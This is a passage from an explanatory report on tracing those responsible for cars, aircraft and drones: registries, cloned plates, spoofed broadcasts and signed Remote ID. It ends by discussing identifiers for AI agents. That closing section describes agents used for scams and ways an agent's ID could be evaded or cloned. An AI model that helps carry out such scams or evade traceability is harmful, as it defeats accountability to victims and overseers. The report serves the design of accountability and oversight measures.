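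One solution is to make the owner pay regardless of who was driving. Many US states do this for offences caught on camera. Under New York's red-light camera law, for example, the owner is liable if the driver had permission to use the car. The owner has a defence if the car was stolen, and a rental company can pass on the liability by naming its customer. Owner liability is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove who was driving. For the same reason, it suits only minor penalties. New York does not treat the fine as a driving conviction, and it would be hard to justify suspending the licence of someone who may not have been in the car.

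Britain instead requires the owner to help find the driver. Under section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, the police can require a vehicle's keeper to give information about who was driving at the time of an alleged offence. In a typical speeding case, the registered keeper must receive a notice within 14 days of the offence, according to the law firm Hodgkinsons' *Failure to Provide Driver Information*. The keeper then has 28 days to reply. Anyone else who can help identify the driver, such as a passenger, must also answer if the police ask. An earlier version of this duty appears in the Road Traffic Act 1960.

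A keeper who does not reply when police ask who was driving commits a separate offence and can receive six penalty points. Ordinary speeding often brings only three, so a driver caught by a speed camera has little to gain by keeping quiet. Section 172 also applies to manslaughter by a driver, but after a fatal crash, six points are little deterrent to someone who is protecting themselves or a relative from prison.

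The keeper has a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with "reasonable diligence". A company must also show that it kept no record of who drove the vehicle and that not keeping one was reasonable. A firm with a fleet of shared vans therefore has good reason to keep a log. If a director's neglect causes the firm's failure to answer, the director can face prosecution too. A company that runs AI agents for thousands of users is in a similar position to the van firm.

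The duty can force drivers to incriminate themselves, because the keeper and the driver are often the same person. Two British motorists argued that this violated their right to a fair trial, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them in 2007.

### Making sure that someone can pay

Even a driver who admits everything may have no money to compensate the victim. Britain therefore makes it an offence to use a car on the road without insurance for injury or damage to other people. *Other duties to give information or documents*, another part of the 1988 Act, also requires the owner to help the police check whether the car was insured. Since 2011 the registered keeper has had to keep the car insured even if nobody drives it, unless they have declared it off the road.

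A licence plate can also lead to an insurer. The industry keeps a database of insured vehicles, so an injured cyclist who has the plate number can find the insurer and make a claim. If the driver was uninsured or can't be found, the cyclist can apply to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, a compensation body that insurers fund from other motorists' premiums. US federal law requires airlines to have insurance but has no general requirement for private aircraft or small drones.

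### The three systems compared

The table compares drones and aircraft in the US with cars in Britain. Cars have the simplest identifier and the strongest rules for identifying the driver through the owner. An aircraft's owner is the easiest for a stranger to look up, and a drone's pilot is the easiest to find at the scene.

| Step | Drone (US) | Aircraft (US) | Car (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number or session ID in a radio broadcast | N-number on the tail or fuselage; 24-bit address in radio signals | Licence plate; VIN on the body |
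| Binding | Factory-set number in tamper-resistant equipment; no digital signature | Paint for the N-number; transponder settings for the address; no digital signature | Screws or adhesive for the plate; stamped metal for the VIN |
| Reading | Phone app near the drone; no duty on anyone to record | Home receiver at roughly 100 to 250 km; large volunteer archives | Eyesight or a camera at close range |
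| Registry | Owner's name available to police but not normally to the public | Whole register open to download, with some names withheld | Keeper's details available to police, and to others with a good reason |
| Making someone answer | Pilot's position or take-off point in the broadcast; fines or loss of licence | Owner on record; pilot often named in flight plans or company records | Duty on the keeper to name the driver; compulsory insurance |

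## How often do these systems find the person responsible?

An identifier's success rate is the share of incidents calling for a trace in which investigators reach the person responsible. For drones, official figures cover parts of this calculation, such as how many registrations list Remote ID equipment and how long police wait for an owner's name. These figures come from different places and years, so combining them would not give a reliable rate, but they show where traces fail.

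Before Remote ID, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed safety inspectors at 11 FAA district offices for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). The inspectors found it hard to gather enough evidence about drone flights. Police reports were their most useful source, but nine of the 11 law enforcement bodies that GAO consulted said officers might not know how to respond to a drone or what to tell the FAA.

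### How many drones have a working identifier?

In April 2025, 13 months after the FAA's grace period ended, half of commercial drone registrations and less than a third of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. These figures come from ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study funded by the FAA. In December 2025, Rupprecht Law did a smaller count that covered only drones made by DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos in the FAA's older aircraft register.

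| Registrations | Total | With Remote ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, April 2025 | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
| Recreational, April 2025 | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |
| Four manufacturers on the older register, December 2025 | 7,459 | 2,847 | 38% |

These figures are shares of registrations, and the share of drones in the air that broadcast could be higher or lower. Some owners may have fitted a module without updating their registration, and some registered drones fly only at club fields where they don't need to broadcast. One recreational registration can cover several drones. The figures also exclude unregistered drones.

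ASSURE also placed Remote ID receivers near airports and recorded more than 5,000 flights. It couldn't calculate a compliance rate from this data because the receivers detect only drones that broadcast. To measure compliance, researchers would need to put a radar or camera beside each receiver and count the drones that only the radar or camera picked up.

Some drones may broadcast a genuine Remote ID number that a search of the registry can't find. A Remote ID serial number starts with a code for the manufacturer, so for its count Rupprecht Law compared the serial numbers on the register with the codes that manufacturers had declared to the FAA. The codes did not match in 4,630 registrations, and only 18 of those showed the code of a company that makes add-on modules. The firm believes that many owners enter the number on the airframe instead of the Remote ID number. Other drones in the count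 may have no transmitter at all, but the register doesn't show which ones. The firm chose the four manufacturers because it deals with them every day, so other brands may do better or worse.

Manufacturers were responsible for some of the early gaps. SkySafe, which sells drone-detection systems, graded seven brands in early 2024, more than a year after manufacturers had to comply. ASDNews (2024) reported that only Skydio got the top grade. DJI had minor issues, while SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec failed to comply. The company found no evidence that any SwellPro drone supported Remote ID. SkySafe has a commercial interest in finding such gaps, and manufacturers may have fixed some of them since.

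When many ordinary drones don't broadcast, a missing broadcast is weak evidence of the pilot's intentions. In interviews for GAO's *Drones* (2024), Justice Department officials said Remote ID might help the FBI tell registered drones from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. Suppose 100 drones fly near a stadium, and four have hostile pilots who switched off their transmitters. If half of the other 96 are also silent, only four of the 52 silent drones have hostile pilots, or one in 13. If only four of the other 96 are silent, half of the silent drones have hostile pilots.

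### Is anyone there to read the broadcast?

Pierce Aerospace, which supplied ASSURE's receivers, estimates that they can detect a drone about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) away in cities and suburbs, and 7 nautical miles (13 km) away in the countryside. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so there is rarely time to bring a receiver to the scene. ASSURE concluded that the lack of a single detection network made it harder to hold pilots accountable.

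A receiver that is already running can provide detailed evidence. ASSURE's data include the flight path and altitude of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. In a city without receivers, investigators might have had only the wreckage and any witnesses.

*Remote Identification Trajectory Coverage in Urban Air Mobility Applications* (2023) models how much of a drone's path lies within range of a receiver. That coverage is important for managing air traffic, but an investigator doesn't need to follow the whole flight and may be able to trace the drone from a single message.

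For years, police also had reason to doubt whether they could legally use some detection equipment. The Wiretap Act protects the contents of communications, and the Pen-Trap Statute restricts the collection of certain information about them. In 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies warned that drone detection systems might fall under these laws, depending on what they captured or recorded.

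The department gave a clearer answer on 24 November 2026, more than two and a half years after full enforcement of Remote ID began. According to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026), the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that receiving publicly accessible drone-identification broadcasts generally does not violate the Wiretap Act. Using cameras, radar and sound sensors is generally lawful too. Using equipment that obtains the contents of other drone communications may still be illegal, and state eavesdropping laws may apply even to equipment that federal law allows.

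The opinion may lead to better data. Charles Werner, director of the nonprofit DroneResponders, said local police had struggled to justify more funding because they had no figures on drone activity (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*). If police were reluctant to install detectors, that would also help explain why so little is known about how often Remote ID works.

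### How long does it take to get a name?

An officer who has a drone's serial number still needs the FAA to match it to an owner. In January 2024 the FAA had only 25 agents nationwide to handle these requests, and they also worked on drug and smuggling cases. FAA officials told GAO that the agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO spoke to said this would significantly delay a response. One big-city police department had expected to look up owners directly.

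Many local police forces had not yet asked for a drone owner's name. The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, and one said it could be useful but did not know how to use it. The FAA had published guides for police on running their own drones, but none on using Remote ID to investigate other people's drones.

GAO interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone groups, many of which sat on FAA committees, so their experience may not be typical. The review also began in July 2022, well before most pilots had to comply. A slow reply does less harm when an officer is close enough to receive the broadcast, because the officer can go straight to the pilot or the take-off point. It matters more if the pilot has already left or the officer is relying on someone else's recording.

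The FAA has since built a faster system. President Trump ordered the FAA to give agencies, including state and local ones, automated real-time access to the personal details behind Remote ID signals, according to Autonomy Global's *Will Trump EO on Counter-UAS Unleash Constitutional Wrath?* In January 2026 the FAA gave GAO documentation of DiSCVR (Drone Information Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting), a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, compliance and flight authorisations. Agencies within the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, opted out and has no direct access, as GAO notes in its updates on the 2024 review.

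Homeland Security was also developing an app to connect law enforcement officers to the FAA's records. It had expected to finish by the end of August 2025, but it did not immediately reply when GAO asked for an update in January 2026, and the item was still open in May. In March 2026, the FAA showed police at a conference in Virginia how to use an application to see registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO accepted the presentation as evidence that the FAA was helping police use Remote ID. The presentation doesn't show how many officers now use the application or how many pilots they have found with it.

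GAO also recommended that the FAA find a way to provide live drone data over a network, which the 2021 rule had left out. The FAA says it will address this in Part 108, its planned rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposed rule would require built-in Remote ID, so operators could not rely on add-on modules. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was due by 7 December.

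### How many pilots do the police catch?

The 2026 World Cup gives some idea of how many pilots break the rules at a major event. By 20 June, nine days into the tournament, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around US venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). On 2 July, Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) reported more than 500 drone seizures since the tournament began. It also reported charges against a 26-year-old Texan who had flown a drone too close to a World Cup event in Houston while trying to film a church.

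Dividing the 500 seizures by the 600 incursions does not give the share of pilots police caught, because the two counts cover different periods and one drone can make several incursions. Police may also seize a drone without finding the pilot, or find the pilot without using Remote ID. Officers at a World Cup match are already watching for drones, but police are rarely watching when someone flies one over a neighbour's garden.

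Police sometimes catch a drone pilot who has never registered. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) describes a Pennsylvania man who used an unregistered drone to drop explosive devices and terrorise his former girlfriend. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2020. When attacker and victim know each other, police have a lead even without an identifier, so the share of drone crimes they solve isn't a good measure of how well Remote ID works. Identifiers are most valuable when the pilot is a stranger to the victim.

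### Aircraft whose owners are hard to identify

A registered aircraft is easy to trace to a name, but the name may belong to a company or trust that conceals who controls the aircraft. The FBI, for example, registered its surveillance planes to fictitious companies.

The FAA's register lists whoever holds legal title to an aircraft. That can be a company that exists only to own the aircraft and whose shareholders appear in no public record. People use such companies for ordinary reasons, including privacy, tax and protection from lawsuits, but also to hide from the police.

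Trusts are common because US law generally reserves aircraft registration for citizens, permanent residents and certain US companies. A foreign buyer can have an aircraft registered in the US by transferring it to a trust run by an American trustee, often a bank or a specialist firm. The buyer can still use the aircraft, but the register shows the trustee's name.

A trustee is usually a better lead for an investigator than a shell company with no staff, because the trustee is a real business that a US court can order to name its client. A shell company may have only a mailing address and an agent who has never met the people behind it. The registry entry is accurate in both cases, but the investigator has to do more work to find someone responsible for a flight. A member of the public, who has no power to demand records, may get no further than the name on the register.

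The number of aircraft with hidden owners is hard to estimate, because a company that flies its own plane looks the same on the register as one that holds a plane for somebody else. Counting every entry that names a company or trust would overstate the problem, since many of them conceal nothing an investigator needs.

Congress tried to expose the people behind all kinds of shell companies with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US. The public would not have had access to the information anyway, so the law would have helped the police more than someone trying to find out who owns a plane overhead.

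### What hit-and-run figures can show

Police can usually check a licence plate in seconds, so they avoid the delays that GAO found with drones. When they fail to find the person responsible, it is more likely because nobody read the plate, the record is out of date, or the keeper won't say who was driving.

The share of hit-and-run cases that police solve can overstate or understate how well licence plates work. Police might identify a driver from a confession, a repair shop's records or a broken piece of headlamp, and counting those cases exaggerates the plate's role. The figures also leave out drivers who stop after a crash because they assume that a witness has their number, even though the plate was effective in those cases. Many of the drivers who left may have thought that nobody could identify them, so police might solve only a small share of hit-and-run cases even if plates were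 very effective.

Researchers could learn more by starting with crashes in which a witness or camera recorded a full plate number. They could then count how many numbers led to the current keeper, how many keepers identified the driver, and how many victims received compensation. If police found the keeper in nearly every case but could prove who was driving in only half, better plates would make little difference, and a stronger duty on keepers to identify the driver might help more.

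### Does being traceable deter people?

To test whether traceability deters people, researchers need to compare people who can expect to be traced with similar people who can't. This is difficult with licence plates because governments generally introduced them for all cars at once, often together with other changes, such as Britain's higher speed limit in 1903.

Researchers could also test whether the fear of being identified deters crime by comparing places. Some US states require only a rear plate, and cities install plate-reading cameras at different times. A fall in crime after a city installs cameras would be hard to interpret, though, because cameras can also reduce crime by helping police arrest repeat offenders, and offenders might move to streets without cameras. A convincing study would have to separate these effects from deterrence.

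Drone pilots do not always obey the rules, even when they are broadcasting an identifier. ASSURE's receivers picked up only drones that were broadcasting, and some of those flew above the usual 400-foot limit. A few may have had permission, which ASSURE could not check from the signals.

Before the Remote ID rule, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and their colleagues studied pilots' behaviour with a receiver designed for DJI drones. Most of the drones they detected in controlled airspace lacked approval, and a third flew too high, according to Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. That study and ASSURE's used different equipment, so comparing them would not show whether Remote ID changed how people fly.

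Deterrence also depends on pilots knowing the rules. Some pilots enter restricted airspace by mistake, and GAO lists finding and educating them among the possible uses of Remote ID. A pilot who doesn't know about a restriction can't be deterred from breaking it, but may comply next time if an officer traces them and explains it.

Early evidence from drones may understate how much traceability could deter people. In 2024 many local police did not know how to use Remote ID, and those who did could wait two days for an owner's name. A pilot who knew this had little reason to worry about the broadcast. Deterrence could be stronger once officers can look up owners on the spot and pilots hear of other pilots being fined.

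## How are vehicle identifiers forged, and how are forgeries found?

A driver or pilot who doesn't want to be found can show no identifier, invent one, or copy a genuine one from another vehicle. A copy is usually the hardest to detect because it passes a registry check.

### Missing and unreadable identifiers

Some British drivers remove their plates, and others fit "ghost" plates, which have a transparent film that stops cameras from reading them. Police in England are testing goggles that can detect ghost plates, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. A roadside witness may still be able to read a ghost plate, but Britain relies heavily on its more than 18,000 plate-reading cameras, which make about 90 million readings a day.

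One in 15 vehicles may have illegal plates, according to a parliamentary group's estimate reported in Bodyshop Magazine's *One in 15 number plates illegal, finds APPGTS report*. The estimate covers every kind of modified, non-compliant plate, so it doesn't show how many drivers are hiding from cameras. According to Regtransfers, the inquiry's funders were the RAC (a motoring organisation), the plate manufacturers' association and the Motor Insurers' Bureau. The last two may benefit from stricter rules. A standards committee has proposed banning raised characters, so that every finished plate would have to be flat, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2026).

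### Invented identifiers

A made-up plate number fails as soon as a camera or police officer checks it against the register. Fraudsters in Texas avoided this by posing as car dealers and getting the state's system to issue the numbers. They printed temporary paper tags and sold them to drivers who had not bought a car from them. The tags were in the state's records, often under false names. Texas replaced paper tags with metal plates in July 2025. Checking a number against a register is only useful if the register's operator carefully controls who can obtain a number.

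A registry check is less conclusive for drones. A serial number that matches no record may be invented, or the drone's owner may have registered the airframe's number by mistake instead of the Remote ID number. Rupprecht Law believes many owners have done this.

*DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, 2024) points out that observers cannot distinguish a drone's Remote ID broadcast from one sent by a laptop or smartphone within range. A false broadcast could waste police time and endanger other drones. Many small drones have no reliable way to detect nearby aircraft and could use Remote ID to avoid collisions, according to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026).

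Someone can forge an aircraft's track without a radio transmitter by sending false data to a flight-tracking website. In one prank, the map on ADS-B Exchange showed what appeared to be Air Force One flying strange patterns. The track used a real aircraft's identity for a flight that wasn't taking place. Somebody had fed false location data into the site's network, according to Supercar Blondie's *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*.

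### Copied identifiers

Britain's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) counts how often people contact it about fines or letters for vehicles they don't recognise. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2025) gives these figures:

| Year | Reports to the DVLA | Replacement registration numbers issued | Replacements as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,377 | 112 | 1.5% |
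| 2021 | 7,430 | 61 | 0.8% |
| 2022 | 7,837 | 101 | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 9,848 | 87 | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 10,461 | 136 | 1.3% |
| 2025 (to 31 October) | 9,385 | 137 | 1.5% |

*Number plate cloning spikes by nine per cent* (Bodyshop Magazine, 2026) counts 11,394 reports in 2025, 54% more than in 2020, and treats every report as a case of cloning. The Department for Transport warns that some reports result from mistakes, such as entering the wrong registration number. The figures also omit owners who don't know their plate has been copied because the other car has not yet attracted a fine. The true number of clones could therefore be higher or lower.

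A clone can cause the owner of the genuine plate a lot of trouble. In the Daily Mail's *The number plate cloning crimewave you can't avoid* (2026), a writer describes receiving more than £1,200 in fines while the family's Volkswagen Golf was parked outside their house. When an owner reports a clone, Avon and Somerset Police add a marker to the genuine number, so officers anywhere in the UK may stop the owner until the police are confident that the clone is off the road.

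Cloned plates are also used in serious crimes. Police investigating the murder of a 21-year-old man found a stolen car nearby with three different plates in and around it, according to The Observer's *DVLA urged to curb ‘licence plate Wild West’* (2026). All three numbers belonged to unsuspecting drivers elsewhere in the country. One of the killers had ordered the plates from a supplier on the DVLA's register.

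Suppliers are supposed to check that a customer is entitled to the number, but the Observer's reporters bought a plate with another owner's number without showing any documents. They found that the DVLA had more than 45,000 approved suppliers and six enforcement officers. The binding of a licence plate to a car depends largely on these suppliers, because once made, a plate will fit almost any car.

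In February 2026, Reuters reported an unusually elaborate case in which a large Chinese military drone had made at least 23 flights since August 2025 while transmitting the 24-bit addresses of other aircraft. On most flights it appeared on tracking sites as a Belarusian cargo plane. During one flight it used the address of a British Typhoon fighter, then switched between three others over about 20 minutes. Ian Petchenik of Flightradar24, whose data Reuters analysed, said the pattern did not look like a programming mistake.

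The deception was fairly easy to uncover because the drone kept using the same call sign, YILO4200, which analysts had already linked to a type of Chinese military drone. Some analysts think China was testing or rehearsing the technique. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had similarly accused US military aircraft of posing as civilian ones at least 100 times in 2020.

Evidence on copied Remote ID broadcasts comes mainly from research, and there is no equivalent of the DVLA's count. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could record a registered drone's messages and replay them near a stadium where flying is banned, which might lead the police to investigate the registered owner. In another scenario, a smuggler flies contraband into a prison using a cloned identifier, and guards hesitate to intercept the drone because it appears to be following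 the rules.

### Why a check digit does not stop a forger

Licence plates, ADS-B and basic Remote ID give an identity without proving it. *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022) notes that even a drone's identifier can be "merely an unsubstantiated claim".

A vehicle identification number (VIN) appears to have some protection, because the ninth of its 17 characters is a check digit on cars made for the North American market. To test a VIN, you convert any letters into digits using a published table and multiply each digit by the weight for its position. The weights, in order, are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 10, 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. You add the results and divide the sum by 11. The remainder must match the ninth character, where X stands for 10.

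The simplest example is a VIN of seventeen 1s. Each digit is 1, so the weighted sum equals the sum of the weights, 89. Dividing 89 by 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which matches the ninth character, so the number passes.

Suppose a clerk types 2 instead of 1 at the end. The last weight is 2, so the sum rises to 91 and the remainder to 3. The ninth character is still 1, so the number fails the test. The test catches any error in which one digit replaces another. Such an error changes the sum by the difference between the two digits times the weight. Since 11 is prime and neither the difference nor the weight is a multiple of it, the remainder must change. (If the ninth digit is the wrong one, the remainder stays the same but no longer matches it.) The test misses some errors with letters, because A and J, for example, both count as 1.

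The check digit in a VIN was only meant to protect against carelessness, and a forger can get it right. Someone inventing a VIN can choose the first eight and last eight characters and calculate the ninth, which is the check digit. A copied VIN already has the right digit.

### What a digital signature adds

A digital signature also lets anyone test a number with arithmetic, but only the holder of a private key can produce a number that passes. A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works.

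The owner publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. To sign the message "2", the owner raises 2 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 18. Anyone can check this signature by raising 18 to the power of 3 and dividing by 55. The remainder is 2, which matches the message. The signature 18 would not work for any other message, so a forger cannot reuse it.

With numbers this small, a forger could try every possible signature. They could also work out the secret number, 27, by noticing that 55 is 5 × 11. Real RSA systems typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which makes both methods impractical.

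### Signed broadcasts for drones

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has designed the Drone Remote ID Protocol (DRIP) to add signatures to Remote ID broadcasts. The signatures go in a part of the broadcast that the existing industry standard reserves for authentication.

1. Each drone has a private key and a matching public key. A mathematical function turns the public key into a 16-byte identifier. Someone with a different key can't claim the same identifier, because their public key would produce a different one.
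2. A registry signs an endorsement, a short message confirming that it has registered the identifier and its public key. A higher authority endorses the registry in the same way. The chain ends with an authority whose public key is already stored on the observer's phone.
3. The drone broadcasts these endorsements during the flight. It sends its own at least once a minute and those of the higher authorities at least once every five minutes.
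4. At least once every five seconds, the drone signs something new, such as its latest position, along with the times between which the message is valid.
5. The observer's phone checks all the signatures. The observer must also compare the signed position with other evidence, such as where they can see the drone.

DRIP addresses one of the FAA's 2021 objections to authentication, that receivers might need an internet connection to get the right keys. The drone broadcasts its own public key, and the endorsements let a phone verify that key offline. The optional signature scheme in the industry standard, by contrast, relies on an online service.

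A 64-byte signature is also too large for a single transmission over the older form of Bluetooth that drones have to support, which carries only 25 bytes at a time. A drone using DRIP therefore splits the signature and adds extra data so that the phone can reconstruct one missing piece. To save space, the drone can sign a list of short codes calculated from its recent messages instead of signing each message in full. In an example from Wiethuechter and colleagues, one second of ordinary messages and an endorsement takes 16 transmissions. Signing the ordinary messages in full raises the total to 36, while signing a list raises it to 25.

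Veara and colleagues propose a lighter alternative. Their drone attaches a code to each message, calculated with a secret key, and reveals the key shortly afterwards so that receivers can check the messages they already have. An attacker can't use the revealed key to forge new messages, because receivers reject any new message that depends on it. In the team's tests, this cut the time needed to authenticate a message from 1.2 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Receivers have to wait briefly before they can check a message, and they need to contact an online service at some point to confirm who owns the keys.

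### What signatures leave open

An attacker can still replay an old signed message. DRIP limits this by giving messages an expiry time, typically a few minutes after the drone signs them, and by requiring the phone or observer to compare the reported position with where the drone is seen. If a message gives a position over a river while the observer sees the drone over a car park, the phone or observer must reject it as though the signature were wrong. This comparison may be difficult at night or when several drones are flying close together. Even a match doesn't prove that the visible drone holds the key. Wiethuechter and colleagues acknowledge that the drone's operator could be working with the key holder, or that the key holder could be watching the drone and signing its position in real time.

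Stolen keys are a more serious problem, because a thief who copies a private key can sign new messages that look exactly like the owner's. Veara and colleagues propose creating new keys for every flight, so that keys taken from a captured drone would soon be useless. This doesn't prevent theft, and it depends on protecting the phone that generates the keys.

If a registry accepts false names, as the Texas tag system did, a valid signature will lead to a person who doesn't exist. DRIP therefore suggests different labels for the observer's screen. "Verified" means that the signatures and position are correct. "Trusted" also means that the registry has vetted the people it registers and that the observer has decided to trust that registry.

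A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position.

No country appears to require DRIP. In 2024, Wiethuechter and colleagues listed only Japan as requiring any authentication, and Japan used its own scheme. Some operators could still benefit from using DRIP voluntarily. For example, a police force could sign its own drones' broadcasts so that officers could recognise them. But as long as most honest operators' drones send unsigned messages, a missing signature is weak evidence that a stranger's drone is broadcasting a false identity.

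### Testing a claim against physical facts

Police can sometimes detect a cloned plate without examining either car. Suppose a camera in London reads a plate, and ten minutes later a camera in Newcastle, about 400 km away, reads the same number. A single car would have had to travel at 2,400 km/h, so if both readings are correct, one of the cars has a cloned plate.

The cameras may misread plates. If Britain's cameras misread one plate in 10,000, they would produce 9,000 wrong numbers a day, so someone should check the photographs before sending out a patrol. The photographs may also help show which car is the clone, which the speed calculation can't do. The calculation also needs sightings of both cars. The Daily Mail writer's Golf was parked at home, away from the cameras, so there might have been no sighting to compare with the clone's. A clone that stays near the original can also escape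 detection, because one car could plausibly have made both trips.

The same test exposed the Chinese drone. On 18 November 2025 it was flying under the Belarusian cargo plane's address when the real plane took off near Belarus, bound for Tehran. Flight-tracking sites could spot this because they combine signals from receivers around the world. Nobody is required to collect Remote ID broadcasts in the US, so two drones could use the same serial number in different cities without anyone noticing.

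Radar can directly test an aircraft's claimed position, though hobbyists using tracking sites don't have access to it. US air traffic controllers see ADS-B positions together with radar data, and their equipment automatically compares the two, according to Plane & Pilot's *No Ghosts in the Air*. This is one reason the analysts and diplomats who spoke to Reuters thought the Chinese drone was unlikely to fully deceive controllers or military radar.

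Receivers on the ground can also check an aircraft's reported position by timing its signal. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the reported position is 15 km closer to one receiver than to another, the signal should reach the nearer receiver 50 microseconds earlier. If it reaches both at the same moment, and their clocks agree, the reported position is wrong.

To check a drone's broadcast position, Dickerson and colleagues use signal strength, which ordinary Remote ID receivers already measure. The signal should be stronger at receivers close to the broadcast position and weaker at those further away. They simulated six receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 metres, and a drone that broadcast a position 200 metres from its true one. After 20 seconds of broadcasts, their test detected the false position 67% of the time, with one false alarm in every 1,000 cases where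 the position was true. They calculated that no test of this kind could do better than 85%.

A bigger lie about a drone's position can be harder to detect, because Remote ID messages don't include the transmitter's power. Without it, receivers can't easily tell a weak transmitter nearby from a powerful one far away. In the simulation, a drone could exaggerate its distance by any amount in at least one direction, and no test could reliably catch it within 20 seconds. Knowing the transmitter's power would give receivers nine times as much evidence in that worst case. The method has not yet been tested on real drones.

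A wrong position doesn't prove that the operator is lying. Someone on the ground can transmit false satellite navigation signals, which make an aircraft calculate and broadcast the wrong position. Such signals affected more than 41,000 flights in July and August 2024, according to industry figures in Aireon's *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation* (2026). A digital signature would not have helped, because each aircraft would have signed the wrong position.

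Finding the source of a false signal may not explain why someone sent it. On 1 March 2025, collision-avoidance equipment on several aircraft approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport warned of another aircraft just above them. The pilots saw nothing, and controllers knew of no traffic there. The alerts continued for three hours, and three flights broke off their landings. The false aircraft appeared to have an older transponder with no 24-bit address, so it had no identifier to look up.

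Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, used the alerts that the affected aircraft had broadcast to work out where the signal came from. With data from only two encounters, they narrowed the source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres. They consider the events consistent with a deliberate cyberattack. In its own analysis, the FAA attributed the events to anti-drone equipment that the US Secret Service was operating near the flight path, according to a letter from members of Congress.

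## How would an identifier for an AI agent work?

A digital signature shows who sent a message only if people know whose key signed it. A drone can have its own key, but an AI agent is software, with no physical object to number, so anyone designing an identifier for agents must decide what it should identify.

### What the number could identify

Suppose an agent fills a forum with fake investment offers, and the forum has kept one identifier from the agent's requests. The information an investigator can get from that identifier depends on what it identifies.

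| The identifier stands for | What an investigator learns | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Which model the agent ran on, and who developed it | Who ran the agent, and for whom |
| The deployer's product | Which company or person ran the agent | Which user it was working for |
| One instance | Which running copy acted, and so which logs to read | The user's name, unless the deployer can link the instance to an account |
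| The user's account | What else happened under the same login | Who the user really is, if the account details are false |
| The principal | The person or organisation the agent acted for | Which of the principal's agents acted, and on what instructions |

A model identifier is most useful to the model's developer, who may find that a fault in one agent affects every other agent built on the same model. But if the developer has released the weights publicly, it may not know who is running them.

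A product identifier, such as ChatGPT Agent's signature, leaves the deployer to work out which user was responsible. An instance identifier would make that search much shorter because it would point to a single session.

A principal identifier leads an investigator directly to someone accountable for the agent. But if a company runs 500 agents, the investigator still has to find out which one acted. A principal identifier is also the worst for privacy, because if a person's agents showed the same number everywhere, websites could pool their records and track that person across the internet.

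Designers can combine these options. An agent could show only an instance number, which the deployer could link to the account of someone who had proved their identity when signing up. Strangers would learn very little, but the trace would fail if the deployer had deleted its logs or accepted a false name.

### A number for every instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea of giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. An instance's ID combines a unique identifier with "attributes", which are other facts that might help people decide how to deal with the instance. The simplest identifier would join a code for the system to a code for the instance.

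Under one tentative proposal, deployers would include three attributes in an agent's ID or link to them. The first is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities and test results. The second is a database of past incidents involving the system. The third is a set of links to any instances that created the agent's current instance or that it created.

The paper uses a phone scam as an example of how those links would be used. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers. Each sub-agent has to give its ID to a telephone company, which stores it with the record of every call. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the deployers and search their logs, with a warrant if necessary. The police then follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

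The police might manage this without IDs, by asking internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses. The paper concedes that in this case IDs may only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue them or by running the agents on their own computers, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without IDs.

An ID needs protection against three attacks. Someone could alter it on its way to the recipient, which ordinary web encryption prevents. Someone could invent an ID and attribute it to a reputable deployer, but recipients could detect the forgery if deployers digitally signed their IDs. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to their own agent, much as a criminal clones a licence plate. To prevent this, the deployer has to tie the ID to what the instance sends, for example with the techniques publishers use to attach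 a signed record of origin to a photograph.

Deployers can't always tell where an instance begins and ends. A user might write a program that combines answers from two companies' chatbots, and neither company would know that its instance was part of a larger agent. A user could also break the link between two sessions by copying the text of one into the other by hand.

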